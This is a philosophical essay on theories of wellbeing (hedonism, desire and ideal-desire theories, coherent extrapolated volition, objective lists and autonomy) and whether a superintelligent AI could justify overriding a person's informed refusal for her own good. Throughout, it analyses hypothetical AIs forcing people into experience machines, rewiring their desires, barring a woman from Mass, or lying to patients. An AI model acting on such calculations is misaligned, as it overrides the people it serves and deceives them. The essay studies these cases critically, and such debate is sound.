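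Weijers raised the share of people favouring the machine from 16 to 55 per cent in three steps. Reducing irrelevant features of the scenario added about 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added another 12. He concluded that a reasonably unbiased version provides no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

Weijers's wording also bears on autonomy. In an earlier run, the students read that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", and 60 per cent favoured the machine for Boris. In the later one, they read that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions. Support fell by six points, which is too small a difference to separate from chance in samples of this size. The surveys don't show that people care much about the difference between actual and perceived autonomy, but Weijers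 didn't ask about it directly.

Basil Smith (2011) objected that wanting to keep one's life may not be a bias. Someone who leaves a machine loses the people and places she loves, and it is rational to hold on to those. Weijers tested part of this on another 101 Americans. He told them that all their family and friends had already accepted machines and would never be in contact with them again, although a machine would supply enhanced copies. The share who accepted rose from 42 to 68 per cent. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, takes this to mean that reality matters less to us than people do.

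That result doesn't help the hedonist much. A woman who turns down a blissful simulation of her husband because it isn't her husband cares about something besides her own experience. Real relationships are one kind of contact with reality, and possibly the kind that matters most. The hedonist's best answer is that life outside would be lonelier once everyone else had entered the machine, so entering would bring a larger gain in pleasure. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

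De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks psychological factors may explain the refusals, and now includes risk aversion among them. He also points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users know they are in a virtual world and meet real people there, so it is a poor model of life in Nozick's tank.

### Two lives that feel the same

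Eden Lin (2016) avoids most of these problems by comparing two lives that are identical in experience, only one of which is in touch with reality, and asking which is better for the person who lives it. A hedonist has to say that they are equally good. Lin doesn't ask whether anyone would plug in, so there is no familiar life to give up and no machine that might break down. Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman (1994) is a similar case. One man's family and colleagues love and respect him, while another's are all pretending for their own gain, and the two men feel exactly the same.

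Rowland tested a version of this on 81 people. He changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and 73 of the 81 said that Boris should choose reality. The survey did not offer "it makes no difference" as an answer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious flaw. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Most said that reality mattered in itself.

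Another objection, the "freebie problem", is that choosing the real life gives up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose it just in case. This is a fair objection to asking what Boris should do. It is weaker against Lin's question, because someone can believe that two lives are equally good and still pick one in case they are wrong.

The bigger limitation is that Lin's version shows at most that contact with reality is worth something, and the AI needs to know how much. The woman in the earlier example would average +3 a year outside and could have +9 in a machine. If contact with reality adds *r* units to each year she spends outside, the machine is still better for her when 9 > 3 + *r*, that is, when *r* is less than 6. With *r* = 1, her forty years outside would be worth 160, and forty years in the machine would be worth 360. An AI that rejected hedonism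 because of Lin's argument might therefore still conclude that she would be better off in the machine.

Showing that *r* is more than 6 would require a case in which people are right to turn down a very large gain in pleasure. Only a case like Nozick's original could show that, and it is the version most vulnerable to status quo bias. Rowland accepts that many people may hold what he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, the view that reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more. This fits De Brigard's finding that many more people would choose the machine when the alternative is prison than when it is Monaco. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, similarly reads people's answers as calculations about trade-offs, not direct intuitions about what is good for them. That would explain why the answers change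 so much with the details.

### Explaining the intuition away

Hedonists can accept that the real life seems better and argue that the appearance is misleading. Matthew Silverstein (2000) claims that pleasure shapes all our desires. On his view, we want to know the truth and achieve things because doing so has usually been pleasant, so even our wish to stay out of the machine comes from pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this depends on psychological hedonism, the theory that only pleasure motivates us, and that people who turn down the machine look like counterexamples to it. A weaker hedonist explanation is more plausible. Dread of the moment of plugging in might explain some refusals, just as dread leads people to put off going to the dentist, but Lin's comparison includes no such moment.

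Roger Crisp, another defender of hedonism, also discusses pairs of lives that feel the same. He suggests, roughly, that human groups did well by honouring people who accomplished things, and that this left us believing accomplishment is good in itself. This debunking explanation doesn't prove the belief false, because a useful belief can also be true. But the argument against hedonism relies on having the best explanation of our intuitions, so the hedonist only needs a rival explanation that is about as good.

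Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2014) suspect that morality is influencing the judgement. The person living the real life also helps others, and we may confuse being a better person with being better off. Some of Löhr's philosophers did give reasons such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". We can test this by removing other people from the comparison. Suppose two mathematicians live alone, and each dies believing that she has proved a great theorem. Only one proof is correct, and nobody ever reads either. If the life with the correct proof still seems better for the person who lived it, her usefulness to others can't be the reason. It does seem slightly better to me, which again suggests that *r* is positive but may be small.

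An AI that knew the moral truth would not need these surveys, because it would know the value of *r*. The surveys and debunking arguments are relevant to our guesses about what it would find.

### Whether anyone may put her in

Everyone in these studies chooses for themselves. Boris decides where to live, and the students only say what would be best for him. Someone who thinks he should choose the machine can still be horrified by the idea of drugging him and putting him in it.

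A hedonist can say the same about the woman in our example. Hedonism implies that she would be better off in the machine, but not that other people may put her there. She might have a right to decide what happens to her body and mind, and then it would be wrong to force her in even though it would benefit her. Similarly, one can believe that a man's spare kidney would do more good in someone else and still think that nobody may take it from him. A hedonist must accept forcing her in only if they also believe that it is always right to do whatever produces the most wellbeing.

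Rejecting hedonism doesn't settle whether the woman's refusal should stand either. If she were in constant agony, someone who valued contact with reality could agree that the machine would be better for her, and would still have to decide whether to override her refusal.

Nozick connects the two issues. His 1974 passage ends with animals, and he argues that until we know what matters to people besides their experiences, we cannot claim that only animals' felt experiences limit what we may do to them. He is right that if something besides experience is good for a creature, we have another reason not to treat it in certain ways. But the limits on what we may do to someone don't have to come from what is good for her. An AI could believe that pleasure is the only thing that is good for people and also that it must not override an informed refusal. It would offer someone the machine, answer her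 questions and accept a refusal, even if it calculated that refusing would leave her with 240 fewer units of wellbeing.

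## Desires as the measure of wellbeing

People may turn down the experience machine because they want things it cannot give them, such as a real family. Desire theory builds on this thought by holding that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, or would want under ideal conditions.

In the simplest version, wellbeing depends only on the desires people actually have. The philosopher Chris Heathwood, who has defended this version at length, counts only what people want for its own sake, not what they want as a means to something else. Lifetime wellbeing is the total strength of the desires that come true minus the total strength of those that don't. On this view, pleasure is good for people because nearly everyone wants it.

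### Why actual desires seem to protect people

Under hedonism, the woman's refusal of the pleasure device mattered only because she would be distressed when the AI ignored it. Under actual-desire theory, her refusal matters directly. An experience she rejects does not benefit her just because it feels wonderful. She may want pleasure, but if she wants more strongly not to get it from an electrode, forcing it on her frustrates the stronger desire to satisfy the weaker one.

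Muehlhauser and Helm distinguish objective satisfaction, where the thing a person wants really happens, from subjective satisfaction, where she believes it has. If only objective satisfaction counts, a woman who wants to make her own way in life doesn't get her wish when an overseer arranges her career, even if she never finds out. Under hedonism, this would not in itself make her worse off. Heathwood, however, has defended a subjective version of the desire theory, which loses this advantage over hedonism because a person in an experience machine believes she is getting what she wants.

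### Where the protection fails

People often want something because they have their facts wrong. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Heathwood can agree, since Fred wants the box only as a means to the diamond.

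The drawback of this reply is that it separates what a person wants from what she asks for, and a superintelligence might claim to know the difference better than she does. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Very few men noticed, and the rest went on to explain why they had chosen it. Some who had picked a solemn face gave answers like "I like her smile". Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people infer their own desires and often get them wrong. But choosing between two strangers' faces at a glance is very different from refusing an electrode after long discussion, and a settled refusal is much better evidence of what someone wants.

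The measure has a more serious problem if the AI can create desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines offering to make someone addicted to a drug. Every morning she will wake with a very strong desire for an injection, and she will always have a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, provided she doesn't wait too long. If the desire has a strength of 5 and she satisfies it daily for forty years, that adds 5 × 365 × 40 = 73,000 units. Suppose she also has ten great ambitions with a strength of 1,000 each. On this measure, the addiction does more than seven times as much for her as achieving all of them, which hardly anyone would believe.

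Muehlhauser and Helm point out that an AI told to maximise the satisfaction of human desires would have reason to change those desires. No utopia could satisfy all the desires people have now, because they conflict between people and often within the same person. It might be more efficient to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. People's objections to being rewired would count against this plan only until the rewiring removed them.

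An electrode can create desires too, as it may have done in Heath's patient B-19. A hedonist can dismiss the patient's button-pressing as craving without much enjoyment, whereas a desire theorist seems to have to count every press as a benefit. Heathwood answers that the desires that matter involve finding something genuinely attractive, not just feeling an urge to act. That may resolve the B-19 case, but an AI that could create an urge could presumably create an attraction as well.

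Parfit suggests counting only global desires, which concern how one's life should go as a whole or over a large part of it. Almost nobody wants to lead an addict's life, so satisfying an addict's daily cravings would add nothing to her wellbeing. But the AI could change a person's global desires too, which raises a question that goes beyond desire theory, whether her earlier or later outlook should decide. Alternatively, satisfying a new desire might only cancel out the need it created. Then the addict gains nothing, but neither does anyone else who gets what she wants, and the AI could give everyone the highest possible wellbeing by removing all their desires.

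Parfit also describes meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit strongly wants the stranger to recover, then forgets the meeting and never learns that the stranger did recover. It is hard to believe that the recovery made Parfit's own life go better. The usual response is to count only desires about one's own life. The woman's refusal still counts, because what happens to her brain is clearly part of her own life.

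### What a better-informed self would want

Ideal-desire theories are meant to correct for mistaken desires. For Peter Railton, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make matters worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie acts as an advisor, and what he wants for the actual Lonnie may differ from what he wants for himself.

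James Griffin's version, in *Well-Being* (1986), counts informed desires, which a person forms by appreciating what the things she wants are really like. Someone who understands friendship wants it because of what she sees in it. This raises the question of whether friendship benefits her because she wants it or because it is worth wanting, and the second answer leads towards an objective list theory.

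Either version avoids the problem of Parfit's addict, because a well-informed woman would not want to acquire the craving. But her actual refusals carry less weight under both versions, because the AI can always ask whether she would still refuse if she knew more.

Connie Rosati (1995) objects that the advisor may be a stranger to the person she advises. Learning everything about every life one might lead would change one's temperament, loyalties and tastes. If the advisor ends up having little in common with the person, it is unclear why the advisor's wishes should settle what is good for that person.

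David Sobel (1994) doubts that any single person could have all the knowledge the advisor needs. To compare possible lives, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who knows a hundred other lives cannot experience what it is like to be an Amish woman who has never heard of other ways of living, because not knowing about them is part of that experience. J. David Velleman (1988) points out that the same facts can be presented in words, pictures or stories, and each may move a person differently. A film of a slaughterhouse might put someone off meat when accurate statistics would not, and "full information" doesn't specify which to use.

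Sobel adds that the advisor might see ordinary human life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and recommend death. A reader commenting on Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's proposal, suggests giving the advisor only knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time. The advisor would then see the person as misinformed rather than hopeless. This limit seems sensible, but it also reduces the number of mistakes the advisor can correct.

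These objections still apply if we assume an AI that knows the moral truth. If Sobel and Velleman are right, there is sometimes no fact about what a person would want with full information, so there is nothing for the AI to know. Their arguments don't undermine modest corrections to a person's desires. Lonnie will probably want water no matter how he learns that he is dehydrated.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

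Yudkowsky's CEV applies the same idea to the whole of humanity. Its definition is deliberately poetic, but he explains each phrase, and together they describe a procedure:

1. The AI works out what people would want if they knew more, as Fred would want box B.
2. It asks what they would want if they thought faster. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
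3. It asks what they would want if they were more the people they wished they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds that Fred really hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. So it leaves the murder out.
4. It imagines people growing up further together, because they change by arguing and living with one another.
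5. Where it cannot predict what they would choose, it leaves the options open and waits for them to decide.
6. It acts where their wishes agree. This is not a simple vote, since a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent.
7. People's own wishes determine which of their desires the procedure counts, and whether it should rewrite or replace itself.

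Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance, she would readily agree with it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before it became obvious, and at a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

He wanted the AI to be slower to do something because our remote future selves would want it than to prevent something because they would object. If they would value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't grasp, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. But in the same essay he decided that rules like this might not belong in the starting procedure, and he left most such protections to be settled by humanity's extrapolated wishes. He guessed that those wishes would produce a bill of rights, but he would not write one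 himself because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

Muehlhauser and Helm recommend this family of theories as the most promising guide for a superintelligence. They argue that human values are too complicated, and too hidden from the people who hold them, for anyone to write down directly. People also have desires about their desires, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Muehlhauser and Helm therefore think an AI should aim at the values people would have after reflection. This would leave room for moral progress, and it might resolve contradictions within a person's preferences, simplify human values and bring different people's values closer together.

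Another advantage concerns created desires. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* treats what is right for a person as the result of extrapolating from the mind she actually has. If she took a pill that made her want to murder children, murdering them would not become right. By the same reasoning, an AI could not make the electrode good for her by first making her want it. This holds only if the extrapolation still starts from her original mind.

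Muehlhauser and Helm also list unsolved problems: which method of extrapolation to use, whose values to include, and how far those values would converge.

### Could anyone work it out, and would people agree?

Michael Prinzing argues in *Friendly superintelligent AI* that extrapolating everyone's wishes would take an astronomical amount of computing power. For each of some eight billion people, the AI would have to catalogue their beliefs and desires, model how they learn, simulate the people whose company would make them wiser, and check the result against the actual person. Bostrom replies that an AI could make good guesses, since people would plainly rather have rich and happy lives than sit on stools in a dark room in pain. Prinzing wants far more precision, given the stakes, and points out that an AI would have no examples of extrapolated wishes to learn from.

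Yudkowsky did not require perfect precision and thought it might be enough to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on something. An AI as capable as the one assumed here could probably do that, so difficulty is not a strong objection. But there is a moral problem if predicting what a woman would think after fifty more years requires a simulation detailed enough to be conscious, because the AI would have to create another person to make the prediction. Yudkowsky admitted that forbidding such simulations might bias the results, and he had no solution.

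Prinzing also expects little agreement. Hermits and Wall Street traders, or communists and libertarians, might still disagree about politics and morality after any amount of reflection, which would leave the AI unable to act on the most important questions. According to Arbital, this is how CEV should work. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the first and not interfere with the second. Disagreement offers some protection against interference, because an AI that acts only on shared wishes will often have to leave people alone.

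One person's desires may also contradict each other. *Superintelligence odds and ends I* (Häggström, 2014) says that we reject a future in which electrodes stimulate our brains' pleasure centres because we would have nothing to strive for. So we want a future, F1, in which something worthwhile is missing. But a future F2 that is otherwise the same and supplies the missing thing must be better, or the thing wouldn't have been worth striving for. By the same reasoning F3 improves on F2, and the series may end back at the electrodes. A reader replied that finding a goal, meeting obstacles and reaching it could be good as a whole sequence. That seems right, and it answers this example because F2 would then lack something F1 had. It doesn't answer Häggström's broader worry that some other contradiction in our values might have no solution.

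### The devout woman

Even if CEV worked perfectly, using it to benefit an individual would raise a problem. Muehlhauser and Helm mention one man who wants to worship Jesus and another who wants to worship Allah, and suggest that their desires might converge if both learned that neither exists. From the believers' point of view, both would then lose what may matter most to them.

Suppose there is no God and the AI knows it. Ruth is seventy and has gone to Mass every day since she was a girl. What she "would want" depends on how far the AI extrapolates her desires.

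| What the AI adds | What Ruth would want | Would she accept this today? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | To go to Mass and serve God | Yes |
| The news that her priest is stealing from the collection | To move to another parish | Yes, once she had seen the evidence |
| Years of study and argument, which make her an atheist | To spend her mornings on something else | No |
| Everything the AI knows | Something she could not understand | She could not say |

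When the idealised Ruth is close to the actual one, the AI helps her in a way she would recognise. By the third row, it could keep her away from Mass and say it was only doing what she would want. The further the idealised Ruth is from the actual one, the more this justification permits what the actual Ruth refuses. Staying close to the actual Ruth avoids this but leaves her mistakes in place. If the AI extrapolates far enough, it reaches a Ruth who knows the moral truth and wants whatever is best, and her "wishes" are then just the AI's own conclusions attributed to her.

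Railton's advisor might be kinder than the table suggests, because Railton asks what an informed Ruth would want for Ruth as she is. If the informed Ruth is an atheist, she might well want a believer of seventy to keep her faith, her friends in the parish and her comfort. But she might instead wish that someone had stopped her decades ago. Either way, someone other than the actual Ruth has decided what is good for her.

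Yudkowsky saw the danger in ordinary life. He wrote that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too ready to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". Neither reason clearly applies to a superintelligence that predicts Ruth accurately and wants only to help her. Yudkowsky accepted this at least in part, since he thought a genie would be little better than a murderer if it explained why Fred's wish was dangerous and then granted it because Fred insisted.

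His caution about a distant "yes" protects Ruth less than it seems to. He thought that ruling out a narrow range of futures should require less agreement than steering people into one, and stopping her from going to Mass would need only the lower level, since it rules out a small part of the life she might lead. He suggested that CEV should set a few background rules and not manage the details of individual lives, which would protect her better. But he also thought that an AI acting on CEV should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because he feared they would stop thinking for themselves. The AI could then change Ruth's life without telling her why, so she would have no chance to agree or refuse.

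Prinzing mentions the reverse case, a zealot who forcibly converts someone and sincerely believes it is for the convert's benefit. Prinzing thinks the zealot is wrong about wellbeing, but Ruth could not make that objection to an AI that was right about both God and wellbeing. She would have to object that it is her life, or that what she would have wanted is no substitute for her consent.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

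Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should not align AI to aggregated human preferences. People say they want accuracy and honesty, but in the moment they reward answers that agree with them, so AI systems trained on approval learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan also object to approaches that represent the full variety of human values, because many widely held values are harmful. They cite an estimate that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly.

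They propose instead that an AI should aim at competence, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt to local customs and legitimate disagreements about values, but not cross those limits to please anyone. They describe this as following people's aspirations rather than their revealed preferences. This is close to ideal-desire theory and could have the same difficulty with Ruth.

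Kazeev and Phan's proposal is distinctive because it forbids the AI to sacrifice honesty for better outcomes. An AI that cared only about results would learn to lie for people's benefit, a danger they call the "paternalism loophole". For example, it might exaggerate its confidence in a treatment because doing so can make patients stick to it. They point out that an AI following CEV would also lie in this way if idealised humanity approved, whereas their proposal forbids it regardless.

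They defend the limits partly by arguing that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help almost any set of goals to succeed. That is true in general, but it is a weak reason against the lie that works, because that lie serves the goal better than honesty would. A stronger reason would be that Ruth is entitled not to be deceived, even for her own good.

Under their rules, the AI could tell Ruth honestly whether it thinks God exists, and could offer her books or an argument. It could not fake a letter from her priest to shake her faith. But the requirement to be honest would not stop it from locking the church door and telling her why. Only the requirement to obey the law could prevent that, and only in a country where the law protects her right to worship.

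## Autonomy as a part of wellbeing

Ruth could say that the AI should let her go to Mass because it is her life. Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If such a theory is true, she can add that running her own life is one of the things that make it go well. Derek Parfit named the view in *Reasons and Persons*, and his examples of what might be bad for us include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. An AI that accepted such a list would have to count secretly steering Ruth's life as a harm to her, even if she never found out.

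### What goes on the list

The legal philosopher John Finnis (1980) names seven basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, religion and practical reasonableness, or using one's own intelligence to choose how to live. Griffin's list in *Well-Being* includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, close relationships and choosing one's own course through life. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, includes autonomy alongside goods such as loving relationships, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. He argues that these goods need not share any underlying feature, and that people's considered judgements support the objective list theory.

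In *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, Fletcher (2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He leaves out autonomy only because he has not tested it. His test is to imagine two people with the same goods and then give one of them something extra. If she now seems better off, that is some evidence that the extra thing belongs on the list.

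Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, applies a test like this to autonomy. He imagines two lives with equal pleasure, friendship, achievement and knowledge, one of them more autonomous, and judges that the more autonomous life is better for the person living it. A critic might say the comparison is impossible because extra autonomy always brings more of the other goods. Hooker replies that autonomy also leads to missed pleasures, ruined friendships and failed projects, so the two lives could still have equal amounts of the other goods.

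Someone who doesn't share Hooker's judgement could treat autonomy as Fletcher suggests we might treat knowledge. Fletcher thinks knowledge may seem good for people only because it involves achieving an aim or exercising a virtue, both already on his list of goods. Autonomy might similarly seem good only because it involves achievement and self-respect. Even if Hooker is right, his test, like Lin's comparison of two lives that feel the same, doesn't show how much the extra good is worth.

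### What an autonomous life needs

The most influential account of the autonomous life is in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) by the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. He thinks a person needs three things to be the author of her own life:

- **Mental abilities.** She must be able to form plans and work out how to carry them out.
- **An adequate range of options.** Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. He also imagines a woman on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her, so that all her choices are about staying alive. Both of them make choices, but neither has an adequate range.
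- **Independence.** Other people must not coerce or manipulate her.

The managed life can meet the first two conditions, since the woman in it thinks clearly and may have more good options than most people. But she lacks independence because the overseer manipulates her.

Hooker, by contrast, holds that a life is autonomous to the extent that the person has a variety of important options, her choices reflect her value judgements, and she has thought about those judgements at least once. If Jack severely restricts Jill's options or controls her values, she lacks autonomy. But an overseer who leaves her values alone, gives her plenty of options and only prevents a few disasters does neither, so on this definition her life may be almost as autonomous as an ordinary one. The list would then give an AI that used Hooker's definition little reason not to manage people in this way. Raz's condition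 of independence seems necessary to explain what the overseer has taken from Jill.

Raz claims that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, and that bad options don't matter to its value. If so, an AI that knew the moral truth could remove every bad option without making anyone's autonomy less valuable. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that both claims are too strong. Wall also disagrees with Raz in *Autonomy and Options*, arguing that to have an adequate range of options, some people may need access to ones that are in some respects immoral. This is plausible, because a man's fidelity to his wife is hardly his own doing if he stays faithful only because an overseer has kept every possible affair out of his reach.

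Wall adds that we should ask whether people have the best range of options, not just whether they have enough. That would give a powerful AI more reason to rearrange people's circumstances, since almost anyone's options could be better. But he also thinks an environment that supports autonomy has a conservative side, which is in tension with eagerly adopting new technology.

Philosophers who agree that autonomy is good for people disagree about how it relates to other goods. Raz holds that people in modern societies, which are built around individual choice, cannot live well without it. Thomas Hurka holds that autonomy is good in itself because a person who picks one option out of ten also rejects the other nine, and so is responsible for more than someone with only one option. But he treats it as one good among several, so enough of the others could outweigh it.

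### The self-limiting argument

If autonomy is part of wellbeing, paternalism has an internal limit that applies even if nobody has a right to be left alone:

1. Autonomy is part of a person's wellbeing.
2. Overriding her informed choice reduces her autonomy.
3. So overriding her benefits her on balance only if the gain in other goods exceeds the loss of autonomy.

Richard Arneson, who defends hard paternalism in principle, accepts this argument. He says that restricting someone's freedom for her own good will "sometimes" be wrong simply because she would lose more in autonomy than she gained. Xian and Mao (2026), in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, object that Arneson can't consistently say this. He holds that a person's attitudes are neither necessary nor sufficient for something to be good for her, but he defines autonomy as pursuing goals that she has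 adopted after reflection. Adopting a goal after reflection is an attitude, so in their view he is making her good depend partly on her attitudes.

Arneson can draw on Fletcher's distinction between what a good consists of and what it takes for that good to benefit someone. Friendship consists partly of affection, so a person who feels no affection for anyone has no friends. It doesn't follow that each good on the list benefits her only if she has a favourable attitude towards it. Autonomy can likewise consist partly of attitudes without making the value of everything else depend on her attitudes. Arneson's position is therefore consistent, but it protects her only in proportion to the value of her autonomy.

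### A superintelligence that loves us

Prinzing proposes that designers should tell a superintelligence to love humanity. He means the love between close friends and family, together with compassion for people in need, and he wants the AI to love everyone equally. In the psychological studies he cites, people across several cultures consistently treat trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect as central to love. The only feature they seem to consider indispensable is investment in the other person's wellbeing for that person's own sake.

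He then gives a version of the self-limiting argument. Love involves caring about wellbeing, and autonomy is an important part of wellbeing, so a loving superintelligence would be "strongly averse to imposing foreign conceptions of the good on us". He supports the claim that autonomy is part of wellbeing by citing the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whose research mostly concerns perceived autonomy.

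An AI can be strongly averse to something and still do it when the benefit is large enough. Prinzing himself says that loving Bea doesn't always mean giving her the house by the sea that she wants, because the house may not be in her interests. But refusing to buy someone a house is very different from forcing her to live in one, and his example shows only that a loving AI would sometimes refuse.

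Prinzing's better argument is in a footnote, where he says that loving is not a maximising procedure and limits what one may do. Someone who killed a healthy man for his organs to save five others could not claim to have loved him. Similarly, a husband who sedated his wife every evening to make her happier could hardly claim to respect her, even if it worked. This argument would protect people better than the self-limiting one, but the protection would come from what love rules out, not from autonomy's value to the person who has it.

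### Putting numbers on it

Suppose the woman's own life contains 50 units of happiness and 30 of autonomy, and a managed life would contain 75 of happiness and 10 of autonomy. If these are the only two goods, her wellbeing is W = H + wA, where H is happiness, A is autonomy and w is the weight on autonomy.

| Assumption | Own life | Managed life |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy counts once | 50 + 30 = 80 | 75 + 10 = 85 |
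| Autonomy counts double | 50 + 60 = 110 | 75 + 20 = 95 |
| Autonomy counts double, and the managed life contains 200 units of happiness | 50 + 60 = 110 | 200 + 20 = 220 |

Her own life is better for her whenever 50 + 30w > H + 10w, where H is now the happiness in the managed life. This is true when w is greater than (H − 50) ÷ 20. The two lives are equally good for her at a weight of 1.25 if H is 75, and at a weight of 7.5 if H is 200. However heavily autonomy counts, enough happiness would outweigh it. A human paternalist could probably never supply that much, but a superintelligence might.

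Finnis would reject the whole table because he thinks the basic goods are equally fundamental and cannot be measured on a common scale. If he is right, the AI cannot show that the managed life is better or worse for her. It might also be unable to say that a trivial loss of autonomy is worth accepting to avoid years of agony, an implication that is hard to believe.

### Making the protection hold

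Other ways of combining the two goods would stop happiness from outweighing autonomy, at a cost.

Autonomy might be a precondition of the other goods. Fletcher allows that some items on the list may be necessary for a good life, however much of the others it contains. The simplest formula, W = H × A, doesn't make autonomy a precondition, because enough happiness can make up for low autonomy. Her own life scores 50 × 30 = 1,500 and the managed life 75 × 10 = 750, but with 200 units of happiness the managed life would score 2,000. A threshold would work. If happiness counts for nothing in a life with fewer than 20 units of autonomy, no amount of it can make the managed life good for her. But babies have almost no autonomy, and it is clearly good for a baby to be happy. The threshold would have to apply only to people capable of autonomy, and its defenders would have to explain why gaining that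 capacity makes happiness without autonomy worthless.

Autonomy might instead have lexical priority, which means that any gain in autonomy, however small, outweighs any gain in happiness, however large. The woman's own life, with 30 units of autonomy, is then better for her than the life the AI offers, with 10, however happy the AI would make her. But a miserable life with 30 units would also be better than a delightful life with 29, and few people would give up nearly all their happiness to avoid a small loss of autonomy such as a seat-belt law.

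A ceiling on how much happiness counts is more plausible, because extra happiness may matter less to someone who already has plenty. But the ceiling has to be low enough for her own life to come out better than the managed one. If autonomy counts double and happiness stops counting at 100, the managed life can reach 120 and still beat her own life at 110. With a ceiling of 80, the managed life can reach only 100, but then any happiness above 80 would do her no good.

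A ceiling also protects people unequally. A man with the same 30 units of autonomy but only 10 of happiness scores 70 in his own life and could have 100 in a managed one, so the AI would override him and leave the happier woman alone. Arneson would welcome this. He points out that people who choose badly tend to be worse off and gain most from paternalism, and he suspects that opposition to it is "an ideology of the good choosers". This is a serious challenge to opponents of human paternalism, and a more serious one if the paternalist rarely makes mistakes. But if the man understands the offer and refuses it, his unhappiness alone is a strange reason to give his refusal less weight than hers.

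### The endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin discussed earlier) had a more radical answer. He distinguished two views of what makes a life good. On the additive view, a person's achievements and relationships are good for her whether or not she endorses them, and endorsing them adds to their value. On the constitutive view, which he preferred, nothing contributes in itself to the value of her life unless she endorses it. His example is a misanthrope who thinks other people's love for him is worthless. On the constitutive view, their love does not make his life better.

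According to the endorsement constraint, nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. If this is true, forcing a happier life on the woman defeats its own purpose. The AI doesn't have to weigh 200 units of happiness against her lost autonomy, because the 200 units don't benefit her until she endorses them. Griffin has a similar condition. Even if an informed Ruth would want to spend her mornings differently, doing so benefits the actual Ruth only once she wants it too. This gives her present refusal more weight than other informed-desire theories do.

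Arneson replies that people can have bad reasons for refusing to endorse good things. He imagines Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it adds nothing to her life because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. It is hard to believe that her mistake makes the poem worthless to her. In a second version, she also loves someone who loves her back, but she accepts a Stoic view that attachments make life worse. She is perfectly content, but because of other things. The endorsement constraint implies that the relationship does her no good.

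Hurka distinguishes a strong version of the constraint, on which things have no value for a person without her endorsement, from a weak version, on which they have less. The weak version handles Samantha's case better, but under it the managed life can again be worth more than the woman's own. If happiness she doesn't endorse counts for half, the managed life is worth 100 + 20 = 120, compared with 110 for her own.

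In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint* (2003), T. M. Wilkinson argues that when people make certain important mistakes, the constraint is either incredible or too narrow to rule out the paternalism that Ronald Dworkin opposed. A man might value his health but refuse a cure because he wrongly thinks it useless. If he has to endorse the cure itself, then curing him does him no good, which is incredible. If he only has to endorse being healthy, the constraint doesn't rule out an AI curing him by force.

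Wilkinson also argues that the constraint has no sensible results for people who change their minds. Parfit mentions poets whose judgement of their own work gets worse with age. If an old poet despises the fine poems of her youth, it is unclear whether her early pride or her later contempt should determine what they were worth to her.

Ronald Dworkin's main defence of the constraint appeals to integrity, which involves living by one's own convictions. Wilkinson replies that integrity doesn't support leaving people alone. In one of Dworkin's own cases, a Jehovah's Witness asks for a blood transfusion that his deepest convictions forbid. Dworkin thinks the man's right to autonomy entitles him to it, but an overseer who cared only about his integrity would refuse.

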